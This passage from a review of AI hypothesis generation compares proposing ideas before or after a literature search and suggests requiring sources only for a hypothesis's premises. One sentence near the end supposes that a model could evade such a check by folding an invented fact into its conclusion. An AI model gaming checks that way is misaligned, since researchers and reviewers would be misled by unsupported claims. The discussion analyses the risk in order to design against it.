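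Papers can help with both problems by giving an independent reason to expect the pattern, and records can suggest ideas that a literature search would not. May and colleagues did not test this combination because they gave the model no papers. The framework for disease trajectories described earlier comes closer, since it finds unusual sequences of illness in patients' records and compares them with the literature. But it uses the literature to judge whether those sequences are new, and its results depend heavily on its settings.

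### Proposing first and searching afterwards

If supplied papers anchor a model, letting it propose an idea before it sees them might help. The system would then search for support, objections and earlier versions of the same idea. A model can still anchor on what it learned in training, as the drift to common diseases in *HypoKG* showed, so this approach may work best if something outside the model chooses the question.

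SciMON partly tests this. In one version, GPT-4 wrote its first idea from the problem and some example ideas, without retrieved inspirations, and the system then compared that idea with earlier papers. The first revision made 54.4% of these ideas more novel, compared with 46.7% to 55.6% for the versions that had inspirations from the start. These figures measure improvement over each version's own first ideas, so they don't show which version ended up with the most novel ones.

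In another comparison from the same study, human raters judged GPT-4's ideas more novel in 45% of pairs when it had received related terms from a knowledge graph, and most of the remaining pairs were ties. This result favors reading first, but the terms were short phrases, which may anchor a model less than whole abstracts do.

The models in *IdeaAnchor* chose a direction from abstracts and then retrieved passages from the full papers. In the 100 pairs of proposals the researchers examined, the passages added methods, comparisons and practical limits, but rarely changed the question or the general approach. GPT-5.4 preferred the proposals with retrieved passages in 69% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the training method and the form of the passages.

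A late search therefore leaves a good idea mostly intact and makes it more specific, but it may do the same for a bad one. Retrieval slightly lowered the untrained model's scores because the search sometimes found evidence that strengthened a weak premise. Xiao and Yu similarly found that a wrong hypothesis can keep agents from finding documents that oppose it. A system could counter this by also searching for the opposite claim, such as "fish oil has no effect on Raynaud's".

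None of these experiments compared the final ideas the same model produced in each order, and none tested the order in medicine. The Medical AI Scientist searched for support after drafting its question-answering design, but nobody scored the first draft.

### Requiring evidence for the premises only

A groundedness score penalizes a new conclusion because no earlier paper supports it. A system could instead require sources for the premises, label the conclusion as untested, and check its novelty separately. The fish oil hypothesis with four published reasons would pass both checks. A version with one invented reason would fail the source check, and a restatement of the standard treatment would fail the novelty check.

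The evidence for this approach is indirect. In *HypoKG* and in tests of HypER, a better fit to the evidence tended to come with lower novelty. But neither study selected hypotheses by checking only their premises, so neither shows whether doing so would preserve more new ideas than an ordinary groundedness filter.

The rule would also need a clear way to separate premises from conclusions. Otherwise, a model could avoid the check by presenting an invented fact as part of its conclusion. NVD-DiffNet, the retinopathy design, relied on the unsupported assumption that diffuse nerve damage is visible in a small photograph. A checker would have to count that as a premise, even if the design's description never stated it as a separate claim.

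Even well-supported premises can lead to opposite conclusions. The hypotheses that indomethacin protects patients with Alzheimer's disease and that it harms them could both pass a check of their premises, and only further evidence about patients could show which was right.
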